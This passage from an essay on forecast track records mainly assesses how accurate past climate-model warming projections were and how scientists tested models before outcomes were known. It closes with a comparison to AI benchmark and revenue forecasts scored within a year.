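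Very fast growth in forcing lowers the implied TCR, because ocean warming lags further behind the forcing. The economist Ross McKitrick re-estimated the implied TCR of all three scenarios and got 1.5°C for A, 1.9°C for B and 2.4°C for C, although all three came from the same model. The measure is reliable only when forcing grows steadily and at roughly the actual rate. Most of the 17 projections meet that condition, since their forcing grew no more than about 1.3 times as fast as actual forcing.

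### Right for the wrong reasons

Most of the models from the 1970s were simple calculations of the Earth's energy balance, with two large errors. They assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once to new forcing, ignoring the heat that the oceans absorb, which led them to project too much warming. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which led them to project too little.

The models' *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide once the oceans have caught up, shows the size of the first error. McKitrick lists values from 2.0 to 2.4°C for all the 1970s models except Rasool and Schneider's, slightly below the IPCC's current likely range of 2.5 to 4.0°C. But a model without an ocean delay produces all of this warming immediately, so the right comparison is with the transient response, the warming at the time carbon dioxide doubles. Its likely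 range is 1.4 to 2.2°C, according to RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* (2017), a page that climate scientists update each year. Most of the 1970s models therefore slightly underestimated the eventual warming but projected it too early.

The climate researcher Nic Lewis addresses the second error in a comment on McKitrick's article. He notes that total forcing has grown more than 50% faster since 1970 than carbon dioxide forcing alone, and infers that an early model that matched both the temperature and the carbon dioxide trends must have been more than 50% too sensitive. His inference applies to few of the models, because most also projected too much carbon dioxide, which partly made up for the missing gases. Among the 1970s projections, only Mitchell's had carbon dioxide growing at about the real rate. That projection's skill was 0.91 on warming over time and 0.41 on implied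 TCR, as we would expect if an overly strong response had made up for overly weak forcing.

Implied TCR can reveal offsetting errors in forcing and response, but not offsetting errors within the response. A model that is too sensitive and also sends too much heat into the deep ocean could have the right implied TCR for decades. Over a century or more, the deep ocean would warm and take up less heat, and the model would begin to project too much warming. Good scores over 30 or 40 years are therefore weaker evidence for projections of 2150 than for projections of 2050.

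Broecker's projection was right partly because of a mistake about natural cycles. In 1975 he argued that a natural cooling had been hiding the effect of carbon dioxide and was about to turn into a natural warming. He took the timing from an ice core drilled at Camp Century in northern Greenland, which seemed to show temperature cycles of 80 and 180 years. Rapid warming did begin in 1976–77, but later cores from other parts of Greenland did not show the cycles. Broecker called his prediction "dumb luck" in *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (2017).

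He added that the warming was still too small to detect. Carbon dioxide had risen from 315 to about 330 parts per million since 1959, enough for about 0.1°C of warming, but temperature could change by 0.3°C from one year to the next.

The projection scored well on both measures, and no comparison with temperatures up to 2010 would have revealed that the cycles were false. Anyone who reused the method in 2010 because of its score would have relied on a natural cycle that does not exist. The carbon dioxide part of the calculation used physics that other scientists could check separately, and that part remains sound.

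McKitrick suspects that the whole group of projections benefited from this kind of luck. The 1970s were unusually cold, and he cites evidence that natural variability added to the warming between the late 1970s and 2008. A model that attributed all of that warming to carbon dioxide could match it only by being too sensitive. If natural variability had supplied much of the warming, however, the pace should have dropped once the natural contribution ended, but it has increased.

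### Adjusting for forcing after the fact

McKitrick called the study interesting and valuable but rejected its conclusion about the models, partly on statistical grounds. He argues that temperature returns to its trend line after a warm or cold spell, while forcing drifts without returning to any fixed line, so a regression of one on the other can look far more precise than it is. To avoid this, he compared yearly changes in temperature with yearly changes in forcing. The models' implied TCRs still did not differ significantly from the observed values, but the intervals for the observed values widened to include zero and negative numbers. He concluded that the record is too short to measure TCR.

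McKitrick's method makes that outcome likely, because the effect of forcing builds up over decades while changes from one year to the next are mostly noise. He concedes that taking yearly changes "wipes out a lot of information in the data". Intervals that wide can't show that the models were wrong, and basic physics gives a separate reason to expect more forcing to cause more warming. His objection is still a good reason to distrust the exact width of the study's intervals, especially for the 2001 projection, which had only 16 years of data.

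McKitrick also removed the estimated effects of El Niño and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo from one temperature record. The eruption had cooled the early 1990s, which made the later warming look steeper. Removing these effects lowered the 1988 to 2017 trend from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade, and Scenario B's trend of 0.28 was then significantly too high by his test. But Hansen had included a hypothetical eruption in Scenarios B and C, and McKitrick did not remove its effect. Hausfather and colleagues had also already judged that Scenario B failed on warming over time, the measure McKitrick used.

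A more basic disagreement is about which errors should count against a forecaster. Hausfather, in *How the DOE and EPA used and misused my research*, argues that even a model with perfect physics would project the wrong temperatures if given the wrong emissions. McKitrick replies, in effect, that the IPCC also published the emissions projections. He reads the study's data as showing that the IPCC has overstated emissions since the 1990s, and carbon dioxide concentrations by even more. If he is right, the adjustment removes some errors in natural science as well as errors about human behaviour, because concentrations depend on how much carbon the oceans and forests absorb.

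To predict how hot 2080 will be, a government needs both the emissions and the physics to be right, so the first test, which 10 of 17 projections passed, is the relevant one. The second test is more useful for judging what a given cut in emissions would achieve.

### Easy baselines and related models

A forecast of no change is an easy baseline for recent projections to beat, so the economist David Friedman, in *Have Past IPCC Temperature Projections/Predictions Been Accurate?*, compared the IPCC's projections with a continuation of the earlier warming trend. The world warmed by 0.11°C per decade from 1910, about when the current warming began, to 1990. Extending that trend to 2018 did much better than the IPCC's 1990 projection and about as well as the three later ones.

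Friedman measured warming from the first year of each period to the last, so an unusually cool or warm first or last year could change his result. McKitrick fitted trends to all the years and found warming of 0.19°C per decade for 1995–2017, compared with the 0.13 projected in the 1995 report. For 2001–2017, the trend was 0.17, almost exactly what the 2001 report had projected. With Friedman's line as the baseline instead of no change, the 1995 projection has a skill of about 0.25 and the 2001 projection about 0.95, while Hansen's Scenario B falls to about 0.1. Friedman also chose this baseline in hindsight, starting the line when the warming started.

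The no-change baseline can have less error than a warming projection over a short period. *Nature Unbound IX 21st Century Climate Change* (2018), a blog article, describes a challenge by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong. Measured against one satellite record, his no-change forecast for 2008–2017 had 12% less error than a projection of 0.3°C per decade that he attributed to the IPCC. The IPCC's 2001 report gave a range equivalent to 0.11 to 0.31°C per decade for 1990–2025, so Armstrong tested a rate near the top of the range, over only ten years.

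Assuming no temperature change was a fair baseline for the 1970s projections, but those are also the projections whose errors cancelled each other. No group of projections in the study therefore both had a fair baseline and was accurate without help from cancelling errors.

The 17 projections amount to fewer than 17 independent successes because the models were closely related, as well as because the periods overlap. Five of the seven projections from the 1970s used a climate sensitivity of 2.3 or 2.4°C, so comparing them with later temperatures tested almost the same value five times. Many of the early modellers took their sensitivity from the same few calculations, such as one that Manabe published with Richard Wetherald in 1967.

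### Old scores and current models

Hausfather and colleagues say that nearly all the models they scored are obsolete for practical use. They scored old models because only those have decades of later temperatures to compare with. If the makers of a long-range forecasting method keep improving it, they will be using a newer version by the time they can check the old one's forecasts.

The old scores still suggest that global temperature depends mostly on physics that even simple models contained. The ten projections from before 1988 came from simple energy-balance models, and their skill on warming over time averaged 0.75. The seven later ones came from general circulation models, which simulate winds and often ocean currents, or from simple models fitted to those models, and averaged 0.63. On implied TCR, the later projections did slightly better, scoring 0.72 against 0.67. The scores are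 good evidence for projections of global temperature from any competent model, but they provide little evidence about whether the extra detail in a new model is right.

Some of the newest climate models simulate global temperature less accurately than earlier ones. Modelling groups run shared experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and each IPCC report uses the latest generation. In *Comparing climate models with observations* (The Climate Brink, December 2025), Hausfather compares three generations with observed warming since 1970. The average of the models from about 2004 (CMIP3) closely matches the observed warming. The average from about 2011 (CMIP5) warms roughly 10% too fast, and the average from about 2020 (CMIP6) warms 23% too fast. The CMIP6 average is too high because it includes a group of "hot models", some of which have a climate sensitivity above 5°C.

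Most of the years since 1970 had already passed when these modellers did their work, and Lewis (2023) argues that this makes the 2011 generation's good match unsurprising. This is a reason to give hindcasts less weight than the forecasts that Hausfather and colleagues scored. But the newest generation matches past warming worst, when it should match best if modellers had simply tuned their models to that warming.

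The IPCC's 2021 report did not use the hot models' projections without adjustment. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller at the German Aerospace Center, told Carbon Brief that the report took account of how well models simulate past warming, along with other observations and theory. Hausfather and others proposed a simpler method that keeps only models with a transient climate response in the likely range of 1.4 to 2.2°C. The remaining models match past warming well, but this isn't independent evidence that they are accurate, because scientists used past warming to help set the range.

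Confidence in current projections therefore depends partly on how well the older projections scored and partly on scientists' judgement about which models to trust. Nobody has yet tested that judgement over several decades.

### Ranges that the IPCC stated

Most of the 17 projections give a single line with no uncertainty range, so they can't be used to test calibration. But the IPCC's 1990 report projected that if emissions continued as usual, warming would average about 0.3°C per decade over the next century, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 0.5°C per decade.

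Whether observed warming has so far been within that range depends on the method and the date of the check. Friedman calculated 0.14°C per decade up to 2018, well below the range. Fitted trends for about the same period are close to 0.2°C, at the lower edge of the range. RealClimate's figure for 1984 to 2025 is within it, at 0.23°C.

The 1990 report's range assumed a path of emissions, and forcing grew about one and a half times as fast in the report as in reality. Dividing by 1.5 gives a central estimate of 0.2°C per decade and a range of 0.13 to 0.33. Observed warming is near the middle of the adjusted range. The report's estimate of how temperature responds to forcing was about right, and the range around it may even have been wider than necessary.

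Still, this is weak evidence of calibration. The top of the range is two and a half times the bottom, so most reasonable models would have fallen within it. The report also gave no probability for the range, because the IPCC didn't use defined terms such as "likely" until 2001. A reader therefore can't tell whether the range was meant to have a two-in-three chance of being right or a nineteen-in-twenty chance.

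The same report gave regional warming ranges for 2030, with low confidence. The IPCC found that warming has stayed within these ranges in the Sahel, South Asia and southern Europe. In central North America and Australia, it has been at or below the bottom of the range, but within the wider range that the report allowed for slower global warming. Because these five results share the same global trend, they are much weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

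The 2001 report projected 0.4 to 1.1°C of warming from 1990 to 2025, a period that has just ended. A trend of 0.23°C per decade over those 35 years amounts to about 0.8°C, which is within the projected range. This is another success for a projection with a wide range, and the first decade's temperatures were already known when the report was published.

### The record warmth since 2023

The study's data end in 2017, and the world has warmed quickly since then. A Concord Monitor column (2026) reports that 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures and that 2025 was the third-warmest year on record. It concludes that the 1990 projection of 0.3°C per decade has held up remarkably well. But a few very warm years do not establish a trend, and the warming rate since the 1980s is still well below 0.3°C per decade.

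The new data improve the scores of projections that had been too warm and worsen those of low projections, such as the IPCC's from 1995. RealClimate puts warming from 1984 to 2025 at 0.23°C per decade, compared with 0.35 in Hansen's Scenario A, 0.29 in B and 0.15 in C. Scenario B is now about 26% too warm, down from the 54% that Hausfather and colleagues found, though part of the change comes from the earlier starting year and the use of a single temperature record. RealClimate's *2025 Updates* (2026) describes the basic story as similar to the previous year's.

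The CMIP3 and CMIP5 models do less well over shorter, recent periods. The Climate Brink puts warming from 2011 to 2025 at about 0.4°C per decade. For trends that begin after about 2002 to 2004, depending on the temperature record, observed warming is above the range that contains 90% of the CMIP3 models. Over the past 18 years, it has also been faster than in 95% of the CMIP5 models. The hot generation of models matches observations better than the others over the past two decades, although it does worst over the whole period since 1970.

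Hausfather doesn't think this proves the hot models right. The 15-year period began with a strong La Niña, the cool phase of the tropical Pacific, and ended soon after a fairly strong El Niño, so natural variability probably added to the trend. He cites an estimate that people are currently causing 0.27°C of warming per decade, which fits the screened models better than the full set. He also points to the apparent slowdown between 1998 and 2012, when the models seemed to be warming too fast. Natural variability and errors in ocean measurements explained much of that gap, and it largely disappeared in later years. The present gap between the observations and the CMIP5 models is larger and in the opposite direction.

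Part of the gap between recent temperatures and the projections may come from forcing. The CMIP3 and CMIP5 modellers had to assume emissions after 2000 and 2005 respectively, and cleaner air has since added to the forcing. Hausfather and colleagues' implied-TCR scores stop in 2017, so they can't separate the effect of forcing on the recent excess from the effect of models that respond too weakly. Until someone extends those scores, the record warmth is a reason to widen the uncertainty around current projections, mainly on the warm side. It does not overturn the finding that the older models projected the long-term trend fairly well.

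A range with a stated probability will soon provide a better test of calibration. In its 2013 report, the IPCC said that 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3 to 0.7°C warmer than 1986–2005 if no major volcano erupted. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a chance of at least two in three. The midpoints of the two periods are 30 years apart, so steady warming of 0.23°C per decade would give 0.69°C, just below the top of the range. If the faster warming of recent years continues, the result will be above the range. One miss would still be little evidence about the IPCC's calibration, since a range with a two-in-three chance of being right should miss one time in three.

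## Tests of climate models that did not take decades

When the IPCC published its first report in 1990, nobody could have checked a warming projection over 30 years, because the oldest one that Hausfather and colleagues later tested dated from 1970. Confidence in the models had to come from physics and quicker tests. Some researchers doubt that such tests can ever support the probabilities that climate scientists attach to their forecasts.

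### Why ordinary calibration fails

In *Distinguishing Uncertainty, Diversity and Insight*, the statistician Leonard Smith (2012) separates "weather-like" forecasting from "climate-like" forecasting. In weather-like tasks, forecasters keep a model for much longer than its forecast horizon, so they collect many forecasts with known outcomes and learn from their mistakes. Three years of five-day forecasts, for example, provide more than 200 separate tests. In climate-like tasks, the horizon is far longer than the life of the model, so forecasters have few or no known outcomes to learn from. A model that makes hundred-year projections for seven years is out of use before any of them can be tested.

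Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, a paper that Smith co-wrote, built an argument on this difference. It has four premises:

1. A projection for 2100 describes a state of the climate that nobody has observed, so it extrapolates beyond the data.
2. Modellers replace each model long before its forecasts come due.
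3. Past observations guided the model's development, so a match with them is not an independent test.
4. Modellers know that every model differs from the real climate in ways that matter. In 2007, for example, the models left out much of the carbon cycle and simulated hurricanes and El Niño poorly.

If all four are true, nobody can check whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. Running many models doesn't solve the problem. Stainforth and colleagues used 408 versions of one model to simulate how winter rainfall around the Mediterranean would change after a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the changes ranged from −28% to +20%. The number of versions near each value depends on how the modellers chose their settings. For example, if they spread the speed at which ice falls through clouds evenly between 0.5 and 2 metres per second, the median speed is 1.25 metres per second. If they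 instead spread the time ice takes to fall one metre evenly between 0.5 and 2 seconds, the median speed is 0.8 metres per second. Neither choice is more correct, but they give different "probabilities" for rainfall.

Stainforth and colleagues think that giving more weight to models that fit present-day observations doesn't help much. If one model is five standard errors from the observations and another is seven, the sensible conclusion is that both are unrealistic. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because modelling groups share textbooks, published results and computing limits.

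Climate modellers accept part of this argument. Gavin Schmidt's *¡AI Caramba!* (2024) describes the climate of 2050 or 2100 as totally outside the sample of past data. The premise about replaced models is less persuasive, because new models keep much of the old physics, so some of the old track record still applies to them.

Stainforth and colleagues also make an exception to the argument for global average temperature, where simple energy-balance calculations give similar answers to the complex models. They accept that this agreement supports the models' ranges. The argument is also not a reason to wait. Smith and Stern (2011), in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy*, compare a much warmer world to a coffee cup dropped from a great height, which will shatter even if nobody can compute the number of pieces.

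Experts must still judge how far to trust the models. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, give an example from the IPCC's 2013 report. The models produced a 90% range for global temperature in 2100, and the IPCC's experts gave the real temperature only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. If errors follow a normal distribution, the experts were treating the true uncertainty as about 1.7 times the spread of the models. They had no archive of past outcomes to justify 1.7 over 1.3 or 2.5, so they had to rely on physics and on the quicker tests.

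### The forecast of cooling after Pinatubo

Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, erupted in June 1991 and put some 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. Using data from a meeting that September, James Hansen's group at NASA estimated that the forcing would be about 1.7 times that of the 1982 eruption of El Chichón in Mexico. They put this estimate into the model that had produced their 1988 warming projections. In *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption*, Hansen, Lacis and colleagues (1992) forecast a dramatic but temporary break in global warming. They expected the cooling to peak at about half a degree late in 1992 and greenhouse warming to resume by the middle of the decade. Before the result was known, Hansen told The Christian Science Monitor (*`Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie*) that the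 eruption was "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

The forecast did well. Parker, Wilson and colleagues found in *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* that the surface cooled by up to 0.5°C for some months in mid-1992. Zimmer (1994), in the magazine Discover, reported that the coolest point came late in 1992 and that temperatures recovered gradually in 1993. The model had also forecast unusually cool summers in continental interiors, and the American Midwest had them in both years.

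The model also made errors in its Pinatubo forecast. Northern winters were warmer over land than it predicted, because the eruption changed the winds. Hansen, Sato and colleagues (1996), in *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, reported that the model cooled the surface somewhat too much. Data from five large eruptions, including Pinatubo, suggest the same bias. The average peak cooling was about 0.25°C, while models of this type typically gave about 0.5°C for eruptions of that size.

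Even a perfect match would have shown little about warming in 2080, because a volcanic haze clears before the oceans have time to respond fully. A simple energy-balance equation shows why:

C × dT/dt = F − λT

T is the temperature change, F is the forcing, and C is the heat needed to warm the surface layer by one degree. λ is the extra heat that the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, so doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes 3.7/λ degrees of warming, which is called the equilibrium sensitivity. Suppose the surface layer is 50 metres of ocean covering 70% of the planet, and the forcing starts at −3 watts per square metre and falls by 63% each year. The peak cooling is then 0.32°C if the sensitivity is 1.5°C, and 0.45°C if it is 4.5°C. Tripling the sensitivity changes the peak cooling by only 0.13°C, not much more than the usual year-to-year variation.

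Pinatubo was therefore a good test of how the model handled sunlight and how fast the surface responds, but a poor test of sensitivity. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in Science, was about right to say that the result validated "at least one component" of the models.

### Hindcasts and tuning

A hindcast, a model run over a past period, can cover a century of warming and takes only as long as the computer needs. But modellers can tune the model to the known answer by choosing values for processes it can't simulate directly, such as the formation of cloud droplets. The developers of CESM2, an American climate model released around 2018, adjusted the effect of airborne particles on clouds so that the model matched twentieth-century temperatures.

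Models with different sensitivities can simulate the same past warming because the amount of cooling from pollution particles is uncertain. Suppose one model has a transient response of 1.5°C and a net forcing so far of 2.5 watts per square metre. Another has a transient response of 3°C, but its particles reflect more sunlight, so its net forcing is only 1.25 watts per square metre. Both simulate about 1°C of past warming. If greenhouse gases then add 3 watts per square metre and the particles stay the same, the first model warms by a further 1.2°C and the second by 2.4°C.

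In 2007, Stephen Schwartz of Brookhaven National Laboratory and others argued that the models had not covered the full uncertainty about particles, and that their good hindcasts had created false confidence. *Clarity on uncertainty* reports the IPCC's reply that its estimates rested on much more than model results. This reply fairly defends the IPCC's conclusions, but it also implies that the hindcasts alone could not have supported them.

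Researchers can make a hindcast a stricter test by withholding some of the data. *Learning algorithms allow for improved reliability and accuracy of global mean surface* describes a method that weights climate models by their performance in one part of the years 1967 to 2016 and tests the result on the rest. The weighting improved the forecasts only when the learning period was longer than 30 years, which left at most 20 years for the test. The people who built the models could still have seen the data withheld from the weighting method.

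Hindcasts are more useful for rejecting models than for confirming them. Thompson and Smith point out that tests on known data can easily show that a model is inadequate but have limited power to show that it is adequate. A model has a serious problem if it fails such a test even though its developers had already seen the data.

### The last ice age

About 21,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air contained much less carbon dioxide. Modellers can put those conditions into a model and compare its temperatures with estimates from sediments and fossil shells. The temperature change since then is several times larger than the warming since 1850, so natural variability has little effect on the comparison. The oceans also had thousands of years to adjust, so the comparison tests the model's equilibrium sensitivity, which modellers could barely estimate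 from the Pinatubo eruption.

Simulating an ice age can expose a fault in a climate model that a hindcast misses, as it did with CESM2. *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2 through simulation of the Last Glacial* gives the model's sensitivity as 5.3°C, compared with 3 to 4°C for its two predecessors. In *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model Version 2*, Zhu and colleagues (2021) ran the model under ice-age conditions, and the simulated world cooled by more than 11°C. A recent reconstruction puts the real cooling at about 6°C. Zhu and colleagues traced the excess to the way the model's clouds respond to temperature, and concluded that its projections of future warming are probably also too high.

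If temperature change is proportional to forcing and the ice-age forcing was −7.5 watts per square metre, a cooling of 6°C implies a sensitivity of 3.7 × 6 / 7.5, or about 3°C. A cooling of 11°C implies 5.4°C, close to CESM2's actual value.

Scientists used evidence from past climates well before anyone could check the warming projections. In 1996, Hansen and colleagues considered why models had overestimated volcanic cooling. They thought a wrong climate sensitivity was an unlikely reason, partly because past climates supported the models' values. But estimates of ice-age temperature and forcing are uncertain. Clouds may also respond differently in a cold world than in a warm one, so a model could match the ice age and still be wrong about 2100. The ice age is better evidence against very high sensitivities than for any exact value.

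### Predicted patterns of warming

Syukuro Manabe, a modeller at a US government laboratory near Princeton, predicted where the planet would warm as well as by how much. The physicist Nadir Jeevanjee lists several of these predictions in The Conversation. In 1967, Manabe's model showed that extra carbon dioxide would warm the surface and cool the stratosphere. In 1975, a larger model showed the Arctic warming two to three times as much as the rest of the globe. Around 1990, a model with a full ocean showed land warming about 1.5 times as much as the sea, and the ocean around Antarctica warming very slowly. Observations have since shown all four patterns.

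The cooling of the stratosphere is the most useful of these tests for identifying the cause of warming. Carbon dioxide in the stratosphere radiates heat to space, so adding more of it cools the air there, which a brighter sun would not do. A scientist who doubted that greenhouse gases were responsible could have predicted that the stratosphere would warm, and observations would have contradicted that prediction.

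Most of these tests were slow, however. Scientists observed the faster Arctic warming with confidence only in 2009, 34 years after the prediction, and Jeevanjee writes that they confirmed the stratospheric cooling only recently. In 1990, therefore, most of the patterns were still unconfirmed predictions. The exception was the contrast between land and sea, which also appeared in the cool continental summers after Pinatubo.

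Patterns are also weak evidence of the amount of warming, because land warms faster than the sea and the stratosphere cools whether the climate's sensitivity is 2°C or 5°C. Jeevanjee chose predictions that had succeeded, and he acknowledges that models can't predict regional climate as well as people would like. For example, the Mediterranean rainfall results differed even in the direction of change.

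### The Charney range

In 1979, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide at about 3°C, with a "probable error" of 1.5°C, or a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel relied mainly on models from two groups, Manabe's, which gave results near 2°C, and Hansen's, which gave results near 4°C. It then widened the range to allow for a value somewhat outside both.

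The IPCC used the same range in 1990, raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007, and returned it to 1.5°C in 2013. It did not narrow the range substantially until 2021, when it combined studies of clouds and other processes with the record of recent warming and evidence from past climates. The new range was 2.5 to 4°C (likely) and 2 to 5°C (very likely), and the best estimate was still 3°C.

| | Central estimate | Range | Stated confidence |
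|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | about 3°C | 1.5–4.5°C | "probable error" |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | likely (at least two in three) |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3°C | 2–5°C | very likely (at least nine in ten) |

The 1979 panel's record does not show that it was underconfident, even though its central estimate has hardly moved and its range was twice as wide as the present likely one. Climate sensitivity is a single number, so it provides only one test. If the panel meant that its range had a two-in-three chance of containing the true value, and was well calibrated, its central estimate would fall within half a degree of the truth about a quarter of the time. So even if the true value is within half a degree of 3°C, such a close result is not rare enough to show that the range was too wide. In the statistics of the time, a "probable error" strictly meant a 50% range. On that reading the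 panel was less confident still, and the chance of coming so close falls to about 18%.

The 2021 figures are also estimates, not observed outcomes, and scientists who had worked with 3°C for forty years may have been slow to abandon it. Even so, the width of the early range looks about right for what the panel knew. It had two groups of models whose results differed by a factor of two, and no way to decide between them. A narrower range centred on either group's result, 2°C or 4°C, would have been hard to defend and would now look wrong.

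Scientists narrowed the range by using other evidence to decide which models' sensitivities to believe. More detailed models did not narrow it by themselves. The sensitivities of the latest generation run from 1.8 to 5.6°C, a wider range than Charney's.

### Whether tested parts make a trustworthy whole

Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, and others have argued for testing climate models one process at a time. *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, from the European weather forecasting centre ECMWF, explains why. The climate's response to emissions passes through a chain of processes, from clouds that change in hours to oceans and ice that take much longer, and a model is only as good as the process it represents worst. Forecasters can test the fast processes every day. The Met Office found that many systematic errors in climate models develop quickly, so short forecasts can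 reveal them.

The case for trusting such tests is that the same physics operates at every timescale. A model whose clouds reflect too much sunlight in tomorrow's forecast will make the same error in a simulation of 2080. The effects of individual processes on global temperature also combine in a known way. Each process, such as a change in clouds or water vapour, adds to or subtracts from λ, the heat lost to space per degree of warming, and sensitivity is 3.7/λ. A scientist who measures every contribution to λ can therefore calculate sensitivity without waiting for 2080.

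The same formula shows how accurate the measurements would have to be. If λ is 1.2, sensitivity is about 3.1°C. An error of 0.4 in the cloud contribution could lower that to 2.3°C or raise it to 4.6°C. The estimate of one component can therefore pass a test that seems strict and still leave a large error in the estimate of sensitivity.

A change to a climate model can improve its short-term forecasts but make its long-term projections worse. This has probably happened with a new British model, which had a climate sensitivity of 5.5°C, up from 3.2°C in its predecessor, largely because of two changes to its clouds and airborne particles. Scientists at the Met Office tested the changes by running four weather forecasts a day for three months and measuring how far the model drifted from reality in the first six hours. The version with both changes had the lowest error score, 0.97, compared with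 1.03 for the version with neither. They found no evidence that the higher sensitivity was wrong, but warned that other processes could still make it so. Palmer (2020), in *Short-term tests for long-term estimates*, saw great potential in such tests, provided that weather and climate forecasters use unified systems. Yet the IPCC judged a year later that a sensitivity above 5°C was very unlikely. Both changes may well have made the clouds more realistic, but in doing so they may have removed an error that had been cancelling another one elsewhere in the model.

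Thompson and Smith object more generally that in a chaotic system, a model whose equations are only slightly wrong can produce badly wrong probabilities, so improving its parts may not improve the forecast. They call this the Hawkmoth Effect. It is a serious concern for regional rainfall, which depends on winds and storm tracks, but less serious for global temperature, because the balance between incoming and outgoing energy limits how far the average can drift. The later scores support this, since even the simple early models mostly came fairly close.

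Tests of the parts of a system can justify confidence in the direction and rough size of a long-range forecast, if the forecaster knows how the parts combine and no untested part could change the total much. To narrow the range, climate scientists also needed evidence about the whole system. The high-sensitivity models passed six-hour tests, but evidence from the ice age and the warming observed since 1970 showed that they were probably too sensitive.

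## AI forecasts scored within months or a few years

AI forecasters rarely need to rely on tests of a method's parts, because many of their forecasts can be checked within a year. Several groups have published such forecasts since 2021 and graded them later. They predicted benchmark scores fairly well in 2025, but companies' revenue and public opinion much less well. Up to the end of 2025, the errors included both overestimates and underestimates of progress. Most of the errors found in 2026 are underestimates, but this is partly because questions are settled sooner when progress is fast.

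### Benchmark scores

An early set of forecasts did badly. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. Forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was 67.5%. Both results were outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were accurate and the four forecasts independent, two or more such misses would happen only about 5% of the time. Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. But progress was slower than Steinhardt's forecasters expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether software can recognise images altered to fool it.

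The forecasts for 2025 did better. AI Digest ran the survey that contained the FrontierMath question and recruited most of its 421 respondents through its monthly newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them reported professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. The respondents already expected AI to matter a great deal soon, so their results may not apply to AI researchers in general.

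Seven of the questions required a numerical answer. For each one, 35% to 39% of respondents also gave an 80% range.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
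| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that a system starts with, and 1 is the level of a human expert's solution.

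The five benchmark forecasts have an average skill of 0.79 when measured, like the warming projections, against a baseline of no change. If the baseline includes the scores that OpenAI announced for o3 while the survey was open, the average falls to 0.69, which happens to equal the average for the 17 climate projections. A baseline of no change is easy to beat here too, because people who followed AI in 2024 expected scores to rise.

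Respondents' largest error was on Cybench, where their forecasts were too low. Some expected companies to hide high scores, while others thought the benchmark was hard and did not extend its existing trend. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Scores had already jumped to 72% with o3, and respondents expected them to climb quickly to about 90%, as scores on other benchmarks had done at that stage. On FrontierMath, the median forecast among people who answered after o3 was about 10% too high, which partly offset the low forecasts made before o3.

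An error of a few points means little because the outcomes are approximate. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, but the model scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests, which determined the final result. The RE-Bench outcome comes from a model that attempted five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

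Epoch AI also used the survey to compare respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. Their average accuracy scores on the benchmark questions were −0.01 and 0.06 respectively, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A difference that small would often arise by chance (p = 0.39). The people with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but after a year neither group had proved clearly more accurate.

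### Revenue, risk and public opinion

Respondents did worst on annualised revenue, which is December's revenue multiplied by twelve. The three companies reached nearly double the median forecast. Part of the error came from AI Digest, which showed respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on August numbers for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while many respondents had reasoned from growth of two or three times.

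Being a good forecaster did not help much. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher now at METR, came third out of the 421, and she reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she predicted about $17 billion. She also predicted too much progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She notes that this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

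On public opinion, respondents would have done better to predict no change, and their skill score is far below zero. They expected the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, to 2%, but it rose only to about 0.6%.

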